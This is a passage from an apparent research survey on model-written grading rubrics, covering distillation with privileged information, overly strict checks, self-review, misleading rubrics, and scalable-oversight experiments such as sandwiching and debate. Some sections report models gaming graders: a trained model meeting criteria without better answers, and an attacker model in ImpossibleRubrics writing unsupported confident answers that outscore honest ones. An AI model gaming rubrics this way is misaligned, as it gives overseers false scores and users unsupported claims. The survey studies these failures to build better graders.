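So a model-written reference lets the judge draw on the author's skill for one question without making the judge more skilled. Shi and colleagues also tried to make the gain last by training on the references. They first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers. The trained model then wrote five answers to each of the 60,000 instructions, compared them in pairs while reading the reference, and learned to prefer its best answer to its worst. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, the model scored 53.9 after imitation alone. With the second stage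 added, it scored 67.5 when it compared answers without references and 73.1 when it used them.

The trained model no longer needs the reference, so it has acquired some of DeepSeek-V3's skill, though it still scores below DeepSeek-V3's 84.8. Weaker references from GPT-4o-mini produced a much weaker model, which scored 44.4, only 1.8 points above the version that compared answers without references.

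### Learning with privileged information

Training with information that will be missing later predates language models. In ordinary supervised learning, a program learns from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and a correct output. Vapnik and Vashist in 2009 considered triples $(x_i, x_i^*, y_i)$, where $x_i^*$ is extra information available during training but not at test time. Bablani and colleagues credit Lopez-Paz and others in 2015 with combining this idea with distillation, the practice of training a student model to match a teacher model's outputs. The teacher gets $x$ and $x^*$, and the student learns to approximate the teacher from $x$ alone.

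A junior doctor could learn this way from the hospital's past patients by reading each patient's notes alongside the biopsy result. The doctor might discover that night sweats with a swollen neck node matter more than they seemed to, and so get better at reading notes. Even the best possible reading of a new patient's notes is still right only 70% of the time, because the training supplied biopsy results only for past patients.

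### Training a rubric author that works without the answer

*Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, in a method called rubric-conditioned self-distillation. The teacher and the student are copies of the same model, so the teacher's only advantage is what it reads. The first of the method's two stages trains a rubric author.

In the first stage, the student reads a question $x$ and writes a rubric $\hat r$. The teacher reads the question and the reference answer $y^*$. It doesn't write a rubric of its own. At each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word), the teacher assigns probabilities to what could come next in the student's rubric, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

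$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_{\hat r \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat r_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat r_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, $\hat r_{<t}$ is the rubric up to position $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the student's probabilities predict a word drawn from the teacher's. Because the student wrote the rubric, the student is corrected on the text it tends to produce.

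In the second stage, the trained author writes rubrics from questions alone. A teacher reads the question and the rubric, while a student reads only the question and writes an answer. The same kind of loss trains the student to answer well, without a judge. The first stage used about 10,000 examples and the second about 30,000.

### What the student can learn from the teacher

Suppose the student has written "States that the remainder is" for the question about $7^n$ divided by 13. The teacher has read the solution and puts all its probability on 9. A student that can't do the arithmetic spreads its probability evenly over 12 answers, so its loss on the next word is 3.58 bits, as in the earlier example. The student can eliminate this loss by learning the method, because the question determines the answer.

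Now suppose the student has written "Gives as the diagnosis" for a patient in the group of whom 70% have lymphoma. The teacher knows the biopsy result and puts all its probability on the right disease. The student sees the same kind of notes whether the patient has lymphoma or tuberculosis. If it puts probability $q$ on lymphoma, its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log_2 q - 0.3 \log_2 (1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals the 0.88 bits that the earlier split of uncertainty assigned to facts from outside. No amount of training reduces it. In general, the lowest loss the student can reach is the information that the teacher's words carry about the privileged item beyond what the question already gives.

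The trained author's rubrics also don't show its uncertainty. If it samples its words, as in the second stage, it names lymphoma for 70% of these patients and tuberculosis for 30%, regardless of which disease each one has. It is then right for only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of them, while an author that always named lymphoma would be right for 70%. Each rubric still looks as definite as one written from the biopsy, because the teacher always knew the diagnosis and so never showed the student a rubric that asks for a biopsy first.

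### What the trained author's rubrics were worth

Gu and colleagues judged the method by how well the final model answered questions from six science and reasoning benchmarks. They used Qwen3-8B as the base model and varied the rubric that the second-stage teacher read.

| Rubric for the second-stage teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model, for comparison | 65.9 |
| One generic rubric for every question | 69.9 |
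| Half the learned rubric, half a rubric for another question | 69.9 |
| A rubric for another question | 70.0 |
| Half the learned rubric | 70.2 |
| Rubric from untrained Qwen3-8B | 69.9 |
| Rubric from untrained Qwen3-14B | 70.7 |
| Rubric from the trained author | 70.6 |

The trained author's rubrics improved on the base model by 4.7 points. When each question was given another question's rubric as a shuffled control, the gain was 4.1 points, so content specific to the question added about 0.6 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher made up for bad rubrics by using the reference answer, but in their description of the second stage, the teacher reads only the question and the rubric. More likely, almost any list of criteria prompts the teacher to reason more carefully.

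Training the rubric author added 0.7 points over prompting the same model without training, and the larger untrained model did as well as the trained one. However, the paper doesn't state whether the untrained authors saw the reference answers. On the three benchmarks where Gu and colleagues compared them, existing reference rubrics beat the learned ones by 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 points. They take this as a sign that the trained author preserves most of the benefit of reference rubrics. But a rubric for the wrong question does nearly as well, so the score can hardly show whether an author has learned to write correct ones. Measuring how accurately a judge grades with each author's rubrics, as in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, would be more sensitive.

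One question in the paper's appendix asks how much hydrochloric acid neutralises a sample of soda lime, a mixture of sodium hydroxide and calcium oxide. The reference rubric requires the final volume, 133.04 cm³. The trained author's rubric, written without the reference, requires the answer to convert the masses, compute the moles, apply the ratios from the balanced equations and "accurately determine the volume". It does not give the volume, even though a solver could compute it from the question. A weak judge with this rubric would have to do the chemistry itself.

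The other example contains an error. The question concerns the number of phonons (quanta of vibration in a solid) at a given frequency, which follows

$$n(\omega) = \frac{1}{e^{\hbar\omega/kT} - 1}$$

and rises with the temperature $T$. One of the trained author's essential criteria asks the answer to emphasise an "inverse relationship" between this number and temperature, which is backwards. Another criterion in the same rubric gives the correct formula. An answer that gets the physics right would miss a criterion worth 5 of the 32 positive points. Gu and colleagues criticise this rubric for repeating itself but don't discuss the error. The matching reference rubric asks how the number varies with temperature and leaves the direction open.

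### Training one model to write criteria and apply them

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, train a single model, STEP-GRM, to be both rubric author and judge. It reads an instruction and two answers, writes criteria, decides which answer is better on each criterion or whether they tie, and then picks a winner. If training rewards only picking the right winner, such a model can choose by superficial features like length and write criteria to justify the choice. Chen and colleagues therefore add two more training signals.

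One of them uses a reference rubric as privileged information. The model first writes its assessment without the rubric. The same model then reads the rubric and recomputes the probability of every word it wrote. Training mainly reinforces the words that the rubric made more likely, using the weight

$$g_t = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(z_t \mid \text{with rubric}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid \text{without})]\big), \qquad \beta = 5,$$

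where $z_t$ is the word, $\pi$ its probability under the model, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the rubric doubles a word's probability, the weight is 0.97, and if it halves the probability, the weight is 0.03.

The other signal comes from a separate small model, the probe, which is given the two answers and one criterion at a time. This part of the main model's reward is the share of its verdicts that match the probe's. If the main model picks answer A on all four of its criteria and the probe returns A, B, tie and A, this part of the reward is 0.5, even if A is the correct winner.

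As far as the paper describes, the rubrics come from another model, Qwen3.5-397B. It annotated about 109,000 pairs with criteria, verdicts and a winner, and Chen and colleagues kept only the annotations whose winner matched the dataset's preference label. The teacher's prompt nevertheless calls the criteria "expert-provided". The privileged rubrics therefore combine a large model's skill with information about the standard, which comes from the preference labels.

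They tested the 4-billion-parameter versions on two benchmarks of answer pairs and on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. For HelpSteer3, the criteria match score measures how well the model's criteria agree with those explanations, and verdict accuracy covers only the criteria that matched.

| Training | Two-benchmark average | HelpSteer3: winner | HelpSteer3: criteria match | HelpSteer3: verdicts |
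|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the annotations only | 77.6 | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Plus reward for the right winner | 78.3 | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Full method without the rubric signal | 78.9 | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| Full method without the probe | 78.6 | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Full method | 79.7 | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding the model only for choosing the winner made it better at that choice and worse at explaining it, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. The rubric signal improved the criteria match by 6.5 points but the choice of winner by only 0.5. Past rubrics had a similar effect on the newest author that Deng and colleagues tested, improving its match with human criteria far more than the judge's accuracy. The model seems to have learned from the rubrics largely which criteria people would list.

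A trained probe with 4 billion parameters gave a better final model than an untrained one with 32 billion (79.7 against 78.9), which suggests that training on labeled verdicts can matter more than size. The paper gives no intervals for these figures, so gaps of a point or less may be noise. Another Qwen model turned the human explanations into reference criteria and scored both the criteria match and the verdicts. It could favour criteria phrased the way Qwen models phrase them.

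### How much survives when the rubric is gone

Training can teach the student to work out recoverable information, such as how to reduce an exponent, if the method is within its abilities. It can also teach general grading habits, such as checking units or penalising advice given without asking about the patient's medicine. It cannot supply a new patient's biopsy result or the private rules of a client the training data never covered.

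Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, roughly compare the effects of privileged information and superior capability with the effect of everything else in a rubric. They first had models answer medical and science questions with the rubric in the prompt. They then used each model with the rubric to teach a copy that never saw one, and tested the copy on new questions. The table gives the gain in rubric score, in points.

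| Model | Medical: rubric in prompt | Medical: after training | Science: rubric in prompt | Science: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 44.0 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.0 | 11.9 | 35.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.2 | 7.5 | 35.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 7.9 | 32.1 | 4.3 |

The trained models kept between 8% and 26% of the gain. These percentages are approximate because the untrained models scored 5 to 9 points higher in the first measurement than in the second. A larger model might have kept more of the gain, since much of a science rubric follows from the question. Still, a team that sees a 40-point gain from showing a model the rubric should not expect training to preserve most of that gain.

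The form of the privileged information affects how much of its benefit transfers to new conversations. Bablani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench conversations with a teacher that was given either the physicians' rubric or a reference answer. On new conversations, the untrained model scored 0.169. Models trained with rubrics scored between 0.203 and 0.215, while those trained with reference answers scored between 0.159 and 0.172, no real improvement.

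They explain the gap by measuring how far a reference answer or a rubric moves the teacher's word probabilities away from the student's. On the student's own text, the average divergence was 0.189 for a reference answer and 0.326 for a rubric. On the text of the reference answer, the divergence for the reference answer rose to 1.666. A reference answer influences the teacher strongly while the text follows it and much less once the student writes something else, whereas a criterion such as "asks which ear drops the patient has" applies to any reply. Physicians wrote the test rubrics as well, so part of what transferred is probably HealthBench's standard.

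The student learns to answer questions in these two experiments and in the second stage of Gu and colleagues' method. Learning to write rubrics may transfer better or worse than learning to answer questions.

### Questions harder than the training set

None of these studies tests a trained rubric author on questions harder than the ones that had references. Gu and colleagues include GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but they use it to evaluate only the final model's answers, not the author's rubrics. They also report small gains on two medical benchmarks, which cover a different subject but not necessarily a harder one. RM-Bench, one of the two benchmarks Chen and colleagues use, has three difficulty levels based on how subtle an answer's error is, but they report only the average across levels.

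The training data, by contrast, mostly leaves out the hardest questions. Chen and colleagues dropped every annotation in which Qwen3.5-397B picked the wrong winner. For the reinforcement stage, they then kept only pairs that their student model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. The first filter removes questions too hard for the annotator, and the second removes those the student always or nearly always gets wrong. The student is therefore trained on few of the questions where an expert's answer would have been most useful.

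There is some reason to expect training to transfer to harder questions that use the same method. An author that has learned to reduce exponents with Fermat's theorem can write the criterion for $7^{100{,}000}$ as easily as for $7^{100}$. If the harder question needs a theorem that no training question used, the author will still write a tidy rubric that asks for a derivation, a check and a final value, but it will be no more likely to know the value than before training. Testing which case applies requires harder questions with known answers that are hidden from the author. The test must also score the rubrics themselves, since a rubric for the wrong question produced most of the gain in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

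## What goes wrong when a capable author has no answer to check against

An author that knows every relevant fact can also fail if it doesn't know what the graders accept. When Asgari and colleagues tested this, their capable, well-informed author wrote rubrics that failed nearly every correct answer.

### All the facts and the wrong standard

The researchers used 12 artificial cloud accounts, each with an inventory containing two planted weaknesses, which a report must mention, and several minor ones, which it may leave out. For each account, they wrote two correct reports and four with one flaw each: a missing weakness, an invented one, one attributed to the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact. They therefore knew which of the 72 reports were correct without grading them. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the inventory, one report and a list of yes-or-no checks. A report passed only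 if it met every check.

The researchers wrote six checks per account by hand, and these passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model than the judge, wrote twelve checks per account from the inventory. These passed only 4 to 8% of the correct reports, or 2% when the judge used just the first eight. The hand-written checks and all twelve of Opus 5.5's caught every flawed report.

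In one account, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off, so there is no record of who has read them. A correct report names these two problems. Opus 5.5's checks also require the report to recommend making the folder private, mention a minor gap such as missing resource locks (which prevent accidental deletion), and give a remedy for each finding. The correct reports fail because they do none of these three things.

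Opus 5.5 had full information about the answer but not about which facts a report must mention or whether it must give advice. The inventory doesn't mark the minor weaknesses as minor, and the prompt required exactly twelve checks without specifying which findings a report must include, so Opus 5.5's strict reading was reasonable. The researchers had already decided what counted when they wrote their own checks. The gap between the two rubrics therefore measures the value of knowing the standard and doesn't show that people write better checks than models do.

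Using Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5 as the judge changed the results by only a few points. Without a rubric, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed 75 to 100% of the reports that missed a weakness, much like the lenient judges without references described earlier.

### Why requiring every check is so strict

If check $j$ passes a share $p_j$ of the correct answers and the checks make their mistakes independently, the share of correct answers that passes all $k$ checks is

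$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_j.$$

If a rubric has ten checks and each wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of correct answers pass all ten. With twenty such checks, 36% pass. No single check looks bad, since each passes 95% of correct answers. Asgari and colleagues calculated this product for each account, and it was within 2 points of the observed pass rate across 12 versions of their rubrics.

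*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of 70 tasks on professional workbooks, ranks models by the share of attempts that meet all of a task's criteria. It has 791 criteria, about 11 per task, so if each criterion wrongly failed 1% of correct attempts, the benchmark would reject about 11% of correct attempts.

A check for something the task never required does much more damage, because it can by itself fail almost every correct answer. Several such checks can also mask each other's effects. In one revised rubric for the payroll account, three checks each failed all the correct reports. An auditor who removed one check at a time would see no change in the pass rate and might conclude that none was at fault.

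Allowing a report to fail one check lets more correct reports pass, but it can also let flawed ones pass. Opus 5.5 also wrote a shorter rubric with four to ten checks per account. It passed 5.6% of the correct reports in an enlarged set of 108, and 69.4% when one failed check was allowed. But in the payroll account, the reports with missing, invented and exaggerated findings each fail exactly one of the hand-written checks, so they would all pass under the same rule.

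If a rubric requires material that the task didn't request and no answer includes it, a weighted sum lowers every score by the same amount, which can push good answers below a pass mark. In training, the model would score higher by adding that material.

Accuracy can be high even when a rubric rejects nearly every report, if most reports in the test set are flawed. Opus 5.5's shorter rubric catches 98.6% of flawed reports but passes only 5.6% of sound ones. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy is $0.9 \times 98.6 + 0.1 \times 5.6 \approx 89\%$. On a balanced set it is 52%, close to chance. Teams often build test sets by planting errors, which makes most of the items flawed.

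### What a pass-or-fail label taught the author

Asgari and colleagues then showed 36 reports from four accounts to Opus 5.5. Each report came with a pass or fail label and the judge's answers under the current checks, but no comments or scores. The payroll account shows how much an author can infer from this information.

| Report | Label | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Names the exposed files and the missing logging, gives no advice | Pass | Advice and minor gaps are optional |
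| Names only the exposed files | Fail | The missing logging is required |
| Names both, but omits old access keys that an extra line of the inventory lists | Fail | Other serious weaknesses are required too |

Opus 5.5 revised the rubric once, dropping the demands for advice and adding an open check on whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the inventory. The revised rubric passed 81 to 83% of the correct reports, up from 5.6%, and still caught every flawed report the original had caught. These figures include the four accounts with labels. On the other eight, the revised rubric passed 75% of the correct reports, so most of the improvement carried over.

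The method also worked on RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked whether a model's answer stays faithful to its source. Opus 5.5's ten general checks passed 43% of the faithful answers. After it saw 48 labeled answers, its checks passed 71% of the faithful answers to other sources and caught 89% of the unfaithful ones, down from 91%. Many of the original failures came from a check against inferences that go beyond the source. Answering a question from several passages often requires a small inference, and the annotators had accepted these.

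The author's own tests did not reveal the mistake in its rubric. In one loop, Opus 5.5 wrote sample reports with the verdicts they should get and revised the rubric whenever the judge disagreed. The judge matched the intended verdicts on 71 or 72 of the 72 samples in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the truly correct reports. The samples meant to pass included advice on fixes, so they reflected the same mistaken standard as the rubric's checks.

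### What self-review removed

Teams commonly ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguity. Asgari and colleagues ran four rounds of this review on both the hand-written rubric and the one learned from labels. The enlarged set includes 12 reports that omit a real weakness the rubric's author hadn't planned for, to test the open check. The table gives the measure that changed most for each rubric.

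| Reviser | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unplanned omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus 5.5, two runs | 5.6%, 11.1% | 25.0%, 8.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus 5.5, same number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5.5, only deleting or merging | 100% | 100% |

The revisers made the checks in the hand-written rubric stricter, mostly by requiring advice on fixes. In the label-taught rubric, they removed or weakened the open check. Opus 5.5 deleted it, and one of its notes calls it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet 5.5 turned it into a fixed list of expected items, which misses anything not on the list. Haiku 5.5 sometimes wrote the expected answer into the check. The revisers saw the inventories and the current checks, but not the labels or which checks came from them, so they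 couldn't know that an awkward-looking check recorded what the graders wanted.

To find out what the deleted checks had been doing, the researchers divided responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit within a group. The split is equal because, if checks are added to the rubric in random order, the first failing check added is enough to fail the report, and each failing check is equally likely to be first. A check's share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. If a flawed report fails only one check, that is a unique catch, and deleting the check would let the report pass.

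Across 12 series of revisions, the revisers deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught something no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report. The revisers thus deleted far more useful checks than harmful ones, while the checks they added caused most of the wrongful failures.

The best safeguard combined two rules. One blocks deleting any check with a unique catch and adding any check with blame. The other freezes every check that came from a person or from labels. Together they kept 9 of 10 series within 5 points of their starting quality. The freeze matters because a check for a rare flaw earns no credit until a labeled report with that flaw turns up.

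The evidence is limited because the cloud accounts are artificial, some results rest on only 12 reports, and every author, reviser and judge was a Claude model. But the main effects are too large to be noise, and self-review did similar damage on RAGTruth, where one round cut the share of faithful answers that passed from 71% to 46%.

### Rubrics that mislead a judge

A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) asked two 8-billion-parameter models to pick the better of two answers. The models also wrote five rubrics per question, which GPT-5 rated from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy in percent on 300 questions with at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad one (rated 1 or 2).

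| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

The bad rubrics lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.7 points, so on at least 35 of the 300 questions it would have chosen correctly without a rubric but chose wrongly with one. The test shows how much harm a bad rubric can do, but not how often such harm occurs. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other, so the bad group contains many that favored the wrong answer. A rubric chosen at random changed accuracy by about 2 points or less.

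Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. When the share of misleading rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the trained Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while an ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%. This training makes a judge safer with a weak author, but it could lead the judge to discard a strong author's corrections.

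A stronger judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes a medical training experiment in which a weak judge increasingly credited answers for criteria they hadn't met. This didn't happen with a strong judge, but judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The trained model had apparently learned to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers.

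### Questions the evidence cannot answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that press for a definite conclusion the supplied documents can't support. In one, the user wants a single percentage, with no hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on treating patients in hospital, so an honest answer would explain that they don't support any percentage.

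A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials of prevention existed. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The author had read everything relevant but mistook missing evidence for evidence of no effect.

The full test has 169 such questions. Eleven models wrote rubrics from the questions and documents, with no hint that the questions had no answer. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 also checked the designed answer against a hidden list of claims that the documents do and don't allow. A rubric counts as exploited if the designed answer contradicts this list and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

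On the 150 questions that all the authors covered, attackers exploited 8% of the rubrics by Opus 5, 10 to 11% of those by the GPT-5.6 models and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. For three older Claude models, most failures came from questions with too little evidence, where attackers exploited 52 to 60% of the rubrics. Questions with a false premise caused no failures. On 45 especially hard questions, an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither drop was statistically significant. Rubrics that stated the hidden list directly had no failures, partly because the check for dishonest answers used the same list.

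The rates depend heavily on the checker. For one fixed set of 45 answers and scores, the exploited share was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker was also trying to cheat. In a small test with answers from a model that never saw the rubric, 13 of 18 questions had at least one honest answer among the five, and the rubric's top choice was honest on all 13. Training lies somewhere between these cases, since a model under training doesn't set out to cheat but learns whatever scores well. Qin and colleagues did not test training.

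### What a stronger author would fix

A stronger author would probably make fewer errors of fact and reasoning. Avoiding the ivermectin error required no outside information, and the strongest authors in that test had the lowest error rates, but the differences between neighbouring models were too small to be reliable. Kawabata and Sugawara also compared rubrics written by a small judge, Tulu3-8B, with those written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Averaged over four benchmarks, Tulu3-8B scored 55.0% with no rubric, 52.8% with its own and 70.4% with the larger model's. Qwen3-32B also read the two answers, so part of this gain may come from criteria that simply favoured the answer it thought was better.

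A more skilled author probably won't make up for a missing standard. Only Opus 5.5 wrote the original security rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how the pass rate changes with the author's skill. The revisions offer a hint, though, because Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three revisers, damaged the hand-written rubric more than Sonnet 5.5 did and about as much as Haiku 5.5 did. A better author might even be stricter about requiring advice, because better security reports usually include it. Some of the gap between model-written and human rubrics in *RubricBench* may have the same cause. A stronger author would, however, make better use of a few labels or a one-line rule such as "advice is optional".

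Criteria that the author didn't think of are a mixed case. In *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rubrics for spreadsheet tasks from the task and the original file. These rubrics passed 42.6% of the wrong spreadsheets and failed only 2.6% of those the benchmark's checker accepted, so their errors were mostly lenient, unlike in the security task. Rubrics from a longer pipeline, which also used the differences between the correct file and the original, passed 29.5% of the wrong spreadsheets.

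They also revised rubrics by comparing attempts from three model families, since a difference between attempts can reveal a missing criterion. Reviewing agents checked 19 of the resulting repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. For 11 of the 19 tasks, the supposedly correct spreadsheet was wrong. One harmful kind of repair accepted a mistake that all three solvers had made. Stronger solvers would make fewer mistakes, but comparing their attempts still can't reveal a mistake they all make.

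### Symptoms to look for

*SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading of legal answers, warns that a poor rubric can cause the same grading error on every answer, so the kind of agreement between judges that Lin measured won't expose it. The table lists patterns that do expose it, several from Hasanbeig and colleagues.

| Pattern | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most known-good answers fail the same few checks | A requirement the task never set | Whether the task asks for it |
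| Two answers differ in an important way but score the same | A missing criterion | What the difference is, and whether graders care about it |
| Every answer gets the same verdict on a criterion | Redundant, or a basic safeguard | Whether a bad answer could fail it |
| The verdict changes when the judge grades the same answer again | Vague wording | What evidence would settle it |
| The judge is more accurate without the rubric | A misleading criterion | Answers on which the rubric changed the verdict |
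| A confident answer outscores one that admits the evidence is missing | A criterion that rewards unsupported claims | Whether the evidence supports any definite answer |
| The pass rate for good answers moves after a revision | A changed standard | Which checks are new or gone, and where the old ones came from |

Some faults can be found before any grading. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) has the rubric author keep a criterion only if it follows from the instruction or the type of task and if substantially different good answers could meet it. The second condition would catch a copied design choice, like the stopping rule in the documentation example. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) measures signals in the rubric's text. The researchers planted defects in expert-written rubrics and could identify each defect from the signals,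 though they planted only one kind at a time.

An auditor can test for excessive strictness with little effort by asking people for ten answers they consider good, each to a different question, and grading them with the pipeline's rubrics. About 99% of the time, a set of rubrics that passes 5% of good answers will pass two or fewer of the ten, and a set that passes 95% will pass eight or more. Detecting smaller faults takes more answers, and testing for leniency takes a separate set of answers that people have marked as bad. The people whose standard the rubrics are supposed to express should mark both sets, because a stronger model's idea of a good answer is what the test has to check.

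## Testing with the answer withheld

An auditor can collect ten good answers to a question only if people can recognise a good answer. Nobody can do this on a superhuman task, meaning one for which no human can supply the reference answer. The closest available test uses questions with known answers. The team hides the answers while the author writes the rubrics and the judge grades with them, as they would on an unanswered question, and then uses the answers to count how often the judge was right.

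Suppose the author solves the remainder problem and writes "the final answer is 9". The hidden solution also gives 9, so most of the judge's verdicts will be right. On the next question, the author mistakenly writes 4 where the solution gives 5. The judge fails every correct answer and passes any answer with the same mistake. The team can't see this error from the rubric alone, but can find it by checking the hidden solution. As with the security reports, the team should record the share of correct answers that pass separately from the share of wrong answers that fail.

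*RubricBench* stores the human rubric in the same record as the question, so *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which presents a method for improving model-written criteria, deletes those fields before building the author's prompt for its baseline. Answers can also leak through tuning, because an engineer who keeps adjusting the author's prompt until the verdicts match the hidden answers ends up measuring how well the prompt fits those questions. *SoK* recommends splitting the data by task rather than by answer script, so that no question used for tuning appears in the final test. The safest questions are those that people answered only after the author's training data ended.

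A poor result can come from the rubric's author or from the judge, and giving the judge a rubric known to be good distinguishes the two cases. *RubricBench* uses its human rubrics this way and treats the resulting accuracy as an upper bound for that judge. The withheld answer may also be only one of several good ones, and *SoK* advises classifying a rubric's differences from the expert's marking sheet before counting them as errors.

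### Sandwiching

The idea of rehearsing on tasks that experts can still check comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra proposed choosing tasks at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group judges how well they did. For example, people with no medical training would try to get reliable medical advice from a model, and doctors would then review it.

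In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) bar the non-experts from using any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote earlier. The experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they evaluate the result. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without expert feedback, because none will be available once the model is better than all the experts.

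In a grading pipeline, the judge takes the place of the non-expert, the rubric is the help it gets from a stronger model, and the hidden answer replaces the expert. Bowman and colleagues also replaced the expert with stored answers, which they used to score people on two multiple-choice tests. The participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

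| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tests, people using the model did better than the people or the model alone. The sample was small, with four people per test and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues also dropped a fifth person from each group who did far better than the others without help (84% and 89%). Dropping them fit the design, which requires non-experts, but it also made an improvement easier to find.

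The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could never happen on a superhuman task. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. But it meant they never had to decide without feedback when a method was reliable enough to use, which is the hardest part of the job. Their confidence would have been a poor basis for that decision. When the group vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

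The two tests contain different kinds of gap. The exam questions need specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. The reading questions are about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they lacked access to the text more than they lacked skill. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested creating non-experts in this second way, by giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. This is easy to do, but it simulates only missing information.

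Another commenter compared sandwiching to a business owner drawing up a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter expected an owner who also knew the law to get a much better contract. In a rubric pipeline, the owner corresponds to the party with information about the standard, and the lawyer to the more capable party. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich protocol to users in the owner's position, who want software but can't fully specify it or check the result. An expert who took no part in the work evaluates the software.

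### Debate with and without a hidden article

No published experiment has used sandwiching to compare rubrics from a better-informed author with rubrics from a more skilled one. The nearest evidence is from debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues, used the same debate format to test gaps in information and gaps in skill. It sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and gave the judge two possible answers to each. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a program verified their quotations from it. In the other six, everyone saw the same material.

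The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone. The right-hand column covers the five text-only sets in which everyone saw the same material.

| Judge | Only the debaters saw the article | Everyone saw the same material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
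| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

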